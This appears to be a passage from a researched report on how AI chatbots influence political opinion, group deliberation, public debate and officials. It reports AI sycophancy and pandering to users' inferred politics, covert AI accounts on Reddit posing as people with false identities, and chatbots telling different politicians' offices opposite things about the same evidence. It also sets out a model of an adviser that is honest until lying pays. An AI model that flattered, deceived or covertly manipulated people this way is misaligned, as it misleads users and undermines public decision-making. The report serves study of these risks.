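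Participants' opinions moved toward the AI's position whether the AI leaned left or right, so a general drift in one direction among participants can't explain the result. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the effect appeared among people of all political leanings.

The researchers also warned some participants, either before or after they wrote, that the AI was biased, but neither warning reduced the shift. This surprised Williams-Ceci, who says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that similar warnings protected people against misinformation in earlier research. Warnings may be less useful to people who think of a claim as their own than to people who are judging someone else's.

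That fits the researchers' explanation that people come to believe what they have written themselves. Suggestions that appeared during writing also had a stronger effect than similar arguments that participants only read. Part of this difference may have a simpler reason, since a writer has to read each suggestion closely enough to accept or reject it, while someone given a page of arguments can skim.

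An earlier experiment by Naaman's team, with about 1,500 people, also found that writing with AI help can shift opinions. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants did not notice the AI's bias. "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded," Naaman said.

These experiments show what happens if a writing assistant has a slant, but not whether the assistants people use every day have one, because the researchers chose the slants and could make them as strong as they liked. A resident who writes to the council with an even-handed assistant may not change their opinion at all. But if a company's assistant leans one way on street closures, telling users about the slant probably won't stop it from shifting their opinions.

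### Conversations in which the AI has no side to argue

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely matches ordinary use. In it, 4,088 Americans gave their views on policy proposals, talked to a chatbot, and then gave their views again. The 65 proposals covered 12 topics, including taxes, benefits, voting rules, energy and chatbot design. Each participant talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1.

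The researchers wanted to observe the models' normal behavior, so in the political conversations their only instruction to the AI was not to reveal its name or maker. Three quarters of participants discussed the policy topic, while the control group talked about travel. People in the policy group sent an average of 6.6 messages over about ten minutes, although two would have been enough, and 72% called the conversation enjoyable.

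About 44% of the policy group said that the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, people's ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on national political issues and 1.30 points on questions about AI chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues counted movement in either direction, so these averages are not comparable with the persuasive effect of 9.4 points out of 100 that Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025. If one person's rating rises by 10 points out of 100 and another's falls by 10, the average movement is 10, but the persuasive effect is zero. The averages also include chance variation in people's ratings. Hewitt and colleagues describe the shifts as modest compared with those in experiments where the AI was instructed to persuade.

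Hewitt and colleagues then compared the direction of the shifts with the results of four deliberative polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had held on the same proposals between 2019 and 2023. In each poll, between 393 and 962 Americans read balanced briefing materials, discussed the proposals in small groups and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. Hewitt and colleagues propose this process as a standard for judging whether an AI's influence is legitimate.

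Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations with a chatbot. This held for both national issues and questions about AI, and in each case a match this close would arise by chance only about once or twice in a hundred times. The control group showed no clear match, so merely taking the survey twice or using a chatbot probably wasn't the cause. The match also held within groups defined by party and by initial opinion.

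The simplest explanation is that people in both settings learned something. A person who hears for the first time how ranked-choice voting works may change her mind in the same way whether the explanation comes from an expert or from Gemini. But similar shifts don't prove that the chatbots were accurate or balanced. Experts chose what went into the briefing materials, and if they share a slant with the models, people would also move the same way in both settings.

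### Six models with similar effects

Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable difference between the six models in how they changed people's opinions. The models differed significantly on one topic, targets for cutting emissions, with a probability of 0.01 that chance alone would produce such a result. But the researchers had tested 12 topics. The probability that at least one of 12 independent tests gives a result that extreme by chance is

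1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11, or 11%,

so this one difference means little.

Participants noticed differences in style. They rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most of these qualities. Yet GPT-5 seems to have changed their opinions in much the same way as the other models did. Users' impressions of a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to its influence on them.

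However, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between models. The researchers divided the roughly 3,070 people who discussed a policy topic among 72 combinations of model and topic, or about 43 people per combination. That is enough to detect a model that shifts opinion strongly in the opposite direction from the others, but not one that shifts it slightly further in the same direction.

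### No fall in polarisation

Deliberative polls often bring opponents closer together, but the chatbots did not. On national issues, the deliberative polls reduced the spread of opinion (the standard deviation) by 0.13 points on the 10-point scale, while the spread rose by 0.11 after conversations with a chatbot. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but changed by only 0.03 in the chatbot experiment, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

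People's opinions were clearly more spread out after talking to the chatbots than before, but the difference from the control group was not statistically significant, so there is not enough evidence to say that the chatbots polarised people.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may not have brought people's views closer together because of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. They did not test this, and the wording of the opening message is another possible explanation. Participants could edit the message, but the supplied version asked the chatbot to help them "explore my own views". A chatbot that follows this request may spend much of the conversation helping a participant work out why she holds her views, whereas a deliberative poll would have seated her with people who disagreed.

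### Do the models lean the same way?

Most studies measure slant by asking models political questions and scoring the answers. A 2024 report by the Centre for Policy Studies, a London think tank, found left-leaning answers in almost all policy categories from 23 of 24 models, according to UNN. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to give a liberal framing to a wide range of events similar to the two in their experiment, including protests against unions and race riots against Black Americans. It did so even when not told to write as a historian. Users may have to ask for a conservative framing to get one.

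The models also seem to lean in similar directions. According to Hewitt and colleagues, *IssueBench*, a 2025 study of how models write about political issues, found that biases are highly correlated across models. That could explain why their six models had such similar effects on people.

One likely reason is that developers train their models on much the same text. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews gives the example of Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, users of X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok answered that she hadn't, which annoyed many conservatives. Matthews says Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers with a few more caveats.

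The similarity between models may not last, because a company can make its own model behave differently. Shu and colleagues mention that Grok wrote racist and antisemitic posts after xAI changed its instructions to allow "politically incorrect" claims.

Any measurement of slant also depends on what the researchers compare the answers with. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, compared 15 models with leading economists, using 45,983 answers that an expert panel had given to 885 economic propositions since 2011. The models usually agreed with the direction of the experts' consensus. But economists and voters often disagree. Few economists think that rent control makes a city's housing more affordable in the long run, for instance, while many voters support it. A model that agrees with the economists on rent control will look accurate in a study that compares it with economists, but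 slanted to the right in one that compares it with voters. On climate policy, agreeing with experts might make it look slanted to the left.

These measurements cover only a small part of the subject, and much of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025. They support the claim that those models shared a moderate left lean on many political questions. It is less clear how strong that lean is in newer models, or how much of it remains in a long conversation with a user who disagrees.

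### The case for convergence

Matthews thinks that a shared lean could be useful. He divides communication technologies into those that make people's views of reality more alike and those that make them less alike. The printing press made views less alike by letting Protestants spread their ideas and letting scholars compare texts that contradicted each other. Social media does the same by giving every user a different selection of stories. American television news made views more alike. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinnertime were tuned to one of three newscasts, which relied on the same sort of official sources.

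Matthews expects chatbots to work more like those newscasts. Social media companies design their algorithms to show each person whatever will hold their attention, while a chatbot behaves basically the same way for everyone until a user gives it context. He doesn't think convergence is good in itself. CBS dismissed the journalist Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of civil rights activists, and the shared view of reality in that period left out a great deal.

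The philosopher Dan Williams makes a related argument in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", an essay on his blog *Conspicuous Cognition*. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes his central claim that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya's summary, Williams bases this claim on commercial incentives. Social media companies earn money from attention, which rewards outrage, but AI companies compete to offer the most intelligent and accurate system, so their models give answers that reflect expert opinion. Chatbots may also explain expert opinion better than experts do, because they can answer each person's objections without getting tired or talking down to anyone.

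Williams points to experiments in which AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. These experiments show that a chatbot can bring people closer to expert opinion, but not that it would do so without being instructed to. In the best-known one, the researchers had told the AI to argue against the theory.

Williams expects chatbots to make only a marginal difference, and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in how people get information. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* has since offered some support, using the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, to argue that social media favours populist views and AI favours experts' views.

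### The case for sycophancy

If chatbots adapt to each user, they may influence opinion more like social media than like television. *AI Pandering (2026)*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, reports a test of ChatGPT and Grok in which other language models played users with different politics. These simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the chatbots, never stating their ideology but letting it show in what they wrote.

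Both chatbots adapted to the user's inferred politics. They changed how much they agreed with the user, recommended different news sources to left-leaning and right-leaning users, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. In 60% to 90% of conversations, they moved toward the user's initial view. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views, and in some conversations the chatbots encouraged them to act on those views.

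Matthews had already named sycophancy as his biggest doubt about his theory, but he was inclined to think that it affects a minority of users after they have given the chatbot a lot of context. The audit found that it begins early in a conversation, which is a problem for his theory if real users resemble the simulated ones. They may not, because a language model playing a partisan might give more hints about its politics than an ordinary person who wants to know whether a vaccine is safe.

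An AI that agrees with everyone can push people's opinions further apart, even if it never makes a false claim. Suppose one resident thinks there is a 60% chance that closing the main street would hurt the shops, and her neighbour thinks there is a 40% chance. Both assume the AI is twice as likely to agree with someone who is right as with someone who is wrong. If it agrees with her, she doubles her odds from 60:40 to 120:40, or 75%. If it also agrees with her neighbour, he doubles his odds that the shops will be fine, and his estimate of the chance of harm falls to 25%. The gap between their estimates grows from 20 percentage points to 50. Neither should have changed their estimate, because an AI that agrees with everyone gives them no evidence about the shops.

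United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* cites two pieces of research on sycophancy from spring 2026, a mathematical proof from MIT and a preregistered Stanford experiment in *Science*, as evidence that chatbots harm people by agreeing with their mistakes. A proof can show that agreement leads people astray under certain assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. The Stanford experiment concerned people's willingness to repair their relationships, which is quite different from their opinions on tax or immigration.

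*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 1,968 people to one of three conversations with GPT-4. The AI was told to strengthen the person's existing view on an issue such as housing or immigration, was told to weaken that view, or avoided politics. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that the AI could increase it. If a chatbot can't reinforce someone's opinion when it is trying to, one that merely agrees may not do so either. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and people who feel strongly about an issue may have little room to become more confident.

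### Can both be right?

Much of the evidence on both sides is about what chatbots write, which users may ignore or never see. This includes the comparison with economists, Grok's replies on X and the audit of ChatGPT and Grok. Of the studies that measured changes in people's opinions, *DeliberationBench* comes closest to testing both sides at once, because its chatbots had no instructions to persuade and its participants were real people with their own politics.

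Convergence can mean a shift toward expert opinion, which mainly concerns Williams, or a smaller gap between people, which mainly concerns Matthews. The first can happen without the second. Suppose one resident's support for closing the main street is 40 out of 100 and another's is 60. After talking to an AI that emphasises the benefits for pedestrians, they move to 45 and 65. Both have moved toward the AI's position, but they are still 20 points apart. *DeliberationBench* gives some support to Williams, since people moved in the same direction as participants who had heard from experts, but none to Matthews, since the gap between the parties stayed the same.

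The match with the deliberative polls also counts against the strongest version of the sycophancy argument, that the chatbots only told people what they wanted to hear. If they had, supporters of a proposal would have become keener and opponents more hostile, and the shifts would not have matched those in the polls for both groups.

The kind of question probably matters too. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last deliberative poll on it, so their experiment did not cover one of the issues on which the audit found pandering. People may have no firm opinion for a chatbot to flatter on many of the proposals it did cover, such as investment in hydrogen or the tax rate on capital gains. Gürdal and Torul found that models matched economists less well where the economists disagreed. On such questions, models have no clear expert view to follow,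 so the user's own view may influence the answer more easily.

Both effects may also be too small to matter much. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade (2026)*, another preprint, argues that AI is more likely to reinforce people's existing habits than to transform their politics, because most people will go on consuming little political news. That is plausible for people who rarely ask a chatbot about politics, but less convincing for those who use one every day for work, health and shopping and tell it a lot about themselves.

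For that person, the balance between the two effects may be changing. Matthews's argument works best when a stranger asks a chatbot a short question and gets roughly the same answer as everyone else. But when a regular user asks about the main street, the chatbot may already have a record from earlier conversations that she owns a shop there.

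## What changes when an AI joins a public debate or a group discussion?

An AI in a private conversation can change one person's mind, but in a shared debate it can also change what other people read, which claims they believe and what the group agrees to. An AI that drafts a group's joint statement has more control over the result than one that answers a question under a social media post, even if it never argues for anything. Researchers have run controlled experiments on AI mediators and AIs that prepare people for discussions. Most of the evidence on AI-written comments and public fact-checking comes from observing what people post. Outsiders know very little about how government officials use chatbots.

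### Drafting a common statement

An AI mediator collects people's opinions and writes a statement that they might all accept. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who emphasised the role of communication in reaching agreement. Suppose five of the town's residents use it to discuss closing the main street to cars. The process has six steps.

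1. Each resident writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each resident would rank the drafts, based on what that resident wrote.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings as if the residents had voted, and picks out the best drafts.
5. The residents rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
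6. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts and holds another simulated election. The residents rank the revised statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election uses the Schulze method, a form of ranked voting that compares the drafts in pairs. Suppose draft A closes the street permanently, draft B closes it at weekends for a trial year, and draft C leaves it open. Two residents rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. Draft B has the fewest first choices, but three of the five residents prefer it to A and three prefer it to C, so B wins. When the 2024 team tested the parts of the system separately, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements people endorsed.

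Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the machine wrote its statements in seconds rather than several minutes. Groups were also less divided after the process. The first statements weighted majority and minority views by how many people held them, while the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more weight than that.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), written by several of the machine's creators, examines what it would take to use such a system for real decisions and identifies a possible source of unfairness in each part. The first model writes the drafts, so if none of them mentions the buses, nobody can vote for one that does. The original system's only safeguard was to prevent identical drafts. The second model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard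 English, which would be like giving them a confusing ballot. The choice of voting rule is political, even if it looks technical, because designers could count everyone equally or give extra weight to the people who are least satisfied.

The machine's designers also prioritized combining opinions fairly over judging their substance. If all five residents wrongly believe a street closure ruined the shops in the next town, their joint statement may repeat the mistake. Tessler and colleagues suggest an AI could help people learn about the subject beforehand, but warn that this could lead participants to predetermined conclusions.

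The original experiments used groups of no more than five. A language model can process a thousand opinions, but people would struggle to check whether its summary was faithful, and a system designed to please everyone may produce a bland statement. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, then combining the tables' statements in groups of ten until one is left. Participants could inspect the statements from every round. The town's 10,000 residents would need four rounds. But if each table dropped any view that only one member held, a view shared by a tenth of the town and spread evenly across the tables would disappear in the first round.

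An AI can also collect people's experiences without looking for a compromise. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that interviews people aloud for 45 minutes, predicts their support for a policy and places them on a map of opinion. Other participants can explore the map and listen to excerpts. In an experiment with 181 people, everyone saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had explored the map found the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more, but they were not consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed. These ratings don't show that the process was fair, since people can feel better about an unfair decision. The software also had considerable influence over what people heard, because it chose the three profiles each participant had to visit.

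### Preparing people before they talk

Even an AI that stays out of a discussion can influence it by talking to people beforehand. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Participants read a neutral introduction to one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Some then spent seven minutes with an AI that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. It was instructed to stay neutral. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed the policy by text chat.

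| Measure (opinions on a 7-point scale) | Talked to the AI | Wrote alone | Watched a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change in opinion from start to finish, in either direction | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Change during the discussion in the gap between a group's most extreme members | −0.56 | −0.45 | −0.37 |

People in all three conditions changed their opinions in the same direction and by about the same amount overall. The AI seems mainly to have made some of that change happen earlier, before people met their group.

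Opinions converged most in the groups that had talked to the AI, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it prepared people to reach agreement. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. In the main text, they show that opinions converged in each condition, but they don't test whether they converged more in one than in another. They also measured convergence from the end of the seven minutes, so the AI groups may have started the discussion further apart and had more room to converge.

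The evidence that the discussions improved is stronger. The researchers scored every message for qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments, and about 62% of the AI groups scored above the median control group. The benefit appeared in groups with both supporters and opponents of the policy. However, the language model that scored the messages had also led the reflection, so it may have favoured its own style of reasoning. Li and colleagues checked its scores against a second model's scores and human ratings of 108 messages, and found them reliable.

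An AI can instead prepare people for a discussion by taking a side. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 people whether economic growth helps protect the environment. Each participant discussed the question with a chatbot that always disagreed, always agreed or gave arguments for both sides. They then discussed it with a person who followed a script, disagreeing at first and gradually moving toward agreement.

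Of the people who talked to the disagreeing chatbot, 59% changed their answer, including those who only said they were no longer sure. The figure was 31% for the balanced chatbot and 33% for the agreeing one, and only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. In their next conversation, which was with another person, users of the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of relevant exchanges, compared with 39% for users of the balanced chatbot and 31% for users of the disagreeing one. People also trusted the disagreeing chatbot less.

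These results are tentative because the study had fewer than 30 people per chatbot, covered a single topic and used an old model (GPT-3.5). They also don't show what happens when an opinionated AI takes part in the discussion itself, where everyone reads the same argument and anyone can challenge it. Song and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people tended to conform when several chatbots made similar arguments, but also others in which an AI that played devil's advocate helped people with minority views to be heard.

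### Writing people's comments for them

People also bring AI into public debates by having it write what they post. Researchers who analysed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum found that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning users both posted comments that leaned increasingly toward their own side. The comments also became less hostile and toxic.

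ChatGPT seems to have caused this by making replies more agreeable, rather than by making people's original posts more extreme or more persuasive. Comments written with AI help tended to echo the post they were replying to, which is what a sycophantic model would do. If liberals mostly reply to liberal posts and conservatives to conservative ones, making every reply a little more agreeable will push the two sides' comments apart.

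The researchers ran several checks to rule out other explanations, including the 2022 midterm elections and wider trends on Reddit. But they didn't randomly assign access to ChatGPT, so their evidence is weaker than an experiment's. Comments also may not show what users believe. A user may post a ChatGPT draft that is more liberal than she is, although Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues' experiments with writing assistants suggest that her opinion may then move toward what she posted.

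A local council could easily misread a debate that becomes more polite as it becomes more divided. If it judges the main street dispute by how angry the letters are, it may think the town is calming down while the two sides move further apart. Long letters also used to show that someone cared enough to spend an evening writing. The council can learn much less about how strongly people feel from three hundred letters that took a minute each.

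### Checking claims under a post

Since March 2025, users on X have been able to tag Grok in a reply to someone else's post and ask whether the post is true. Grok answers in public, so either side of a debate can use it as a referee. According to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), Grok struggled when users asked it to check claims amid fake and recycled footage during the war that June.

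Users now ask AI to fact-check posts on a large scale. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examines a 10% sample of replies that asked Grok questions such as "is this true?" in January and February 2026. The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies about 480,000 over the two months. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. If its verdicts are broadly right, users question true posts about as often as false ones.

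X also has a human system for checking posts, called Community Notes. Volunteers write notes, and X displays the ones rated helpful by people who usually disagree with one another. On the posts that Wack and Warren studied, Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note. It typically answered within a minute, while the median displayed note appeared more than seven hours after the first request to Grok. Grok can also confirm that a post is accurate, whereas X doesn't display notes that do this, however helpful people find them.

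Grok answers quickly, but nobody has to approve its answers, and they are hard to check. Wack and Warren found that only 30% of the answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence.

According to Wack and Warren, the latest version of a study by Renault, Mosleh and colleagues found that Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). This result reflects the difficulty of judging these posts as much as it reflects Grok's ability. An earlier version of the study, *@Grok Is This True?* by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, used 100 posts and found a larger gap, 54.5% against 64.0%.

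In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when the researchers revealed that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to it. Naming Perplexity, a rival system that also answers questions on X, had no such effect. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks, and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. The two systems gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated, so people on different sides of an argument can sometimes each get a fact-check that supports their view.

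Most of Grok's answers reach very few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025, including jokes and general questions as well as fact-checks. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Although these exchanges are public, most probably work more like private advice to the person who asked. A few answers under popular posts may reach far more people, but the median doesn't show how many.

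Grok could also affect public debate by discouraging the volunteers who write Community Notes. Submissions fell substantially around the time Grok launched, but the timing alone doesn't show that Grok was the cause. Bobek and colleagues found no clear link between how many requests to Grok a post received and whether it ended up with a helpful note.

### Joining the argument in disguise

In the best-known case of AI joining a public debate, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over several months, ending in early 2025. Some accounts claimed a false identity, such as a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its users learned about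 the experiment only when the moderators announced it in April 2025.

Users of the forum give an award to comments that change their view. In a draft paper, the Zurich researchers reported that the AI comments earned this award three to six times as often as human comments usually did. They decided not to publish the study after the public criticism, and the figure never went through peer review. The figure also compares AI comments with those of ordinary users, many of whom may have put little effort into theirs.

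Labelling the comments as AI-written might not have made their arguments much less convincing. A label made no difference in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and Bobek and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Chae and Tewksbury with a similar result for fact-checks. But without labels, the forum's users couldn't choose whether to debate a machine, and the moderators couldn't enforce their own rule. Labels would also have exposed the false life stories, since a language model has never counselled anyone. And they would have shown that several accounts making similar points were a single source rather than several people who happened to agree.

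An AI label doesn't show who is running the account, what instructions the AI has or whether its claims are true. A resident who sees "written by AI" under a comment about the main street still doesn't know whether a shopkeepers' association paid for it. The experiment with Grok suggests that naming the system may also lead some people to accept or reject an answer because of the company that made the system.

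### Advising people who hold office

An AI that advises officials can change a decision by persuading far fewer people than one that advises voters. In the close town vote, 101 residents would have to switch sides, but if a seven-member council split four to three made the decision instead, only one councillor would have to switch.

*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, looks at how officials use chatbots in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. AlgorithmWatch then requested his prompts under freedom of information law, and the ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister. In Britain, *New Scientist*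 obtained a short list of prompts from Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, who had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government later rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

Ordinary civil servants use these tools too. The British government's own chatbot, Redbox, had over 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, before the government began to replace it with commercial products. That figure doesn't show whether officials used it to fix grammar or to choose between policies. AlgorithmWatch also points to the tariffs the Trump administration announced in April 2025, which matched a formula that several chatbots suggest for trade deficits, but acknowledges that nobody can prove a connection.

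To see what could go wrong, AlgorithmWatch wrote prompts of the kind that officials might use. In one test, a policy analyst asks a chatbot to reply to two emails about regulating AI, one from a centre-left politician's office and one from a centre-right politician's office. Both emails ask what the evidence most strongly supports. The chatbot told the first office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the second that it favoured caution, with "medium" confidence both times. The difference may have come from the concerns described in each email rather than from the politicians' names. Either way, the two offices would have gone into the same hearing with opposite accounts of the evidence.

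In another test, the chatbot rated the same argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when it came from a university institute and at 0.58 when it came from a foundation that opposes nuclear power. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously if it had convinced an opponent.

AlgorithmWatch describes its tests as small and preliminary, and similar changes to a prompt often made no difference. The tests show that such reversals can happen, but not how often they occur in a real ministry. An official who checked either reply for false statements might have found none, because the problem appears only when someone compares the two.

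### Who sees the AI's contribution, and who can answer it

| Role | Who sees what the AI contributes | Who can answer it | Control over the agenda or wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Everyone in the group | Group members, through criticism and votes | Drafts the final wording, from which members choose |
| Interviewer | Everyone who explores the map | Participants, who can correct their own predicted position | Chooses which experiences others hear first |
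| Preparation partner | One person, before the discussion | That person | Suggests what to think about |
| Ghostwriter | Every reader, usually without knowing that an AI wrote the text | Other users, who think they are answering the person who posted it | Words individual comments |
| Referee | The person who asked and anyone reading the thread | Anyone in the thread | Words the verdict, but users choose the claim |
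| Disguised participant | Every reader, as if a person had written it | Anyone, without knowing what they are answering | Can make one position look more popular than it is |
| Adviser to officials | The official and perhaps a few colleagues | Usually only the official | Can shape both the list of options and the wording of a briefing |

A public answer is easier to correct than a private one, but only if someone challenges it. Anyone on X can dispute Grok's verdicts, yet Grok's median reply gets no response. The Habermas Machine has a better safeguard, because every member of the group gets a chance to criticize the statement before it is final. An AI that advises officials has neither safeguard. Residents who would object to a briefing about the main street may never learn that it exists, and if they do, they probably can't tell which parts came from a chatbot.

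AI can also play these roles one after another in a single decision. Residents might use an AI to write their letters to the council, an official might use one to summarise the letters, and the council might use one to draft a compromise. A councillor who doubts the summary can normally check it against the letters. But if the AI used to write the letters left out the buses, reading them would not show her that anything was missing.

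## How does a record of good answers turn into influence, and when is the trust deserved?

People who have had good answers from an AI become more willing to accept the next one without checking it. This trust is reasonable if the new question resembles the old ones and nobody has more to gain from misleading them this time. It is less reasonable for forecasts and value judgements, which users can rarely check. In British surveys, most people who get political information from AI consider it neutral and accurate. A short warning before a conversation can cut an AI's persuasive effect by a quarter to a half, but warnings did not protect people writing with a biased assistant.

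### Ten correct answers

Suppose a resident starts using an AI and thinks it equally likely to be excellent, meaning right 95% of the time, or ordinary, meaning right 60% of the time. She asks it about her boiler, her tax return and the bus times, and every answer turns out to be correct. An excellent adviser is 0.95 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.58 times as likely as an ordinary one to answer correctly. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, each correct answer therefore multiplies her odds by 1.58. After ten correct answers, the odds that the AI is excellent are

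(0.95 ÷ 0.60)¹⁰ ≈ 99, or 99 to 1.

Then the AI gets the date of a rubbish collection wrong. An excellent adviser makes a mistake 5% of the time and an ordinary one 40% of the time, so the error divides her odds that the AI is excellent by 8, to about 12 to 1. She should still think there is a 92% chance that it is excellent. If the error had come first, the odds would have been 8 to 1 against. She can therefore keep trusting an established adviser after a mistake that would have made her distrust a new one, and five more correct answers would more than make up for the error.

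At 99 to 1, she expects about 95% of the AI's answers to be right, so checking them hardly seems worth her time. But once she stops checking, she stops finding errors, so her trust may stay high even if the answers get worse.

The calculation also assumes that she noticed every error. If she catches only half of them, an ordinary adviser will seem right 80% of the time and an excellent one 97.5% of the time. Ten apparently correct answers then justify odds of only about 7 to 1 that the adviser is excellent, though she may still believe the odds are 99 to 1. She may catch even fewer than half, since participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell when an AI had made things up.

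### Trust on questions nobody can check

The resident can check advice about her boiler by seeing whether the boiler works. If she asks how much traffic a closed main street would push past the school, she can't check the forecast until after the vote. If she asks whether it is fair to make shopkeepers bear the cost, there is no correct answer to look up. Yet the ten correct answers she got on other subjects may make both replies more convincing.

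The record should count for something, but less than it seems to. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI's skill at household questions is the same as its skill at traffic forecasts, and a 50% chance that the two are unrelated. Her confidence that it is excellent at forecasts should be

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.75, or about 3 to 1.

Only a record of forecasts could show whether the AI forecasts well, so a thousand more correct answers about boilers couldn't raise her confidence in its forecasts any further. On the question of fairness, it isn't even clear what "right 95% of the time" would mean.

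An AI that is reliable about boilers can still get basic facts about an election wrong. The think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election. According to Local Government Lawyer, the errors included the wrong election date, wrong information about whether voters needed ID, and an invented expenses scandal. One day of testing is too little to show how often such errors occur, but a voter who misses election day because of such an error can't vote later.

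The record may also belong to a different model. A company can replace the model behind an app without changing the app's name, so ten good answers from last year may be weak evidence about the app's answers today.

### An adviser that is honest until it pays to lie

So far the resident has treated errors as accidents. But an adviser with something to gain might tell the truth on small matters so that people believe it on a large one. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyses how people decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. The reasoning has four steps.

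1. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener doesn't know which.
2. They deal with each other many times, and the listener learns after each decision whether the advice was true.
3. A friend always tells the truth. An enemy can gain by lying, but the listener will never believe it again.
4. The enemy therefore tells the truth as long as future trust is worth more than a lie today. It lies when a decision is important enough to reverse this.

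Suppose the enemy values its future influence at 20. It tells the truth about a bus timetable, because lying would gain it only 1, but it lies to swing the vote on the main street, because that would gain it 50.

Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, show how little a good record may reveal in such a situation. In their example, the board of an organisation such as a trade union club chooses someone for a job five times. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each time. An abler candidate is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its preference. If it chose only once, it would pick the safe candidate, because the abler one would be worth only a third on average.

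With five terms, the board chooses the abler candidate for the first four. Even if he dislikes the board's policy, he follows it for three terms to protect his reputation. In the fourth term he follows it with a probability of one half, and in the fifth, if the board still chooses him, he does what he likes. The board learns nothing about him in the first three terms, because a sincere candidate would have done the same. Its estimate of the probability that he is sincere stays at one in three and rises to one half only after a good fourth term.

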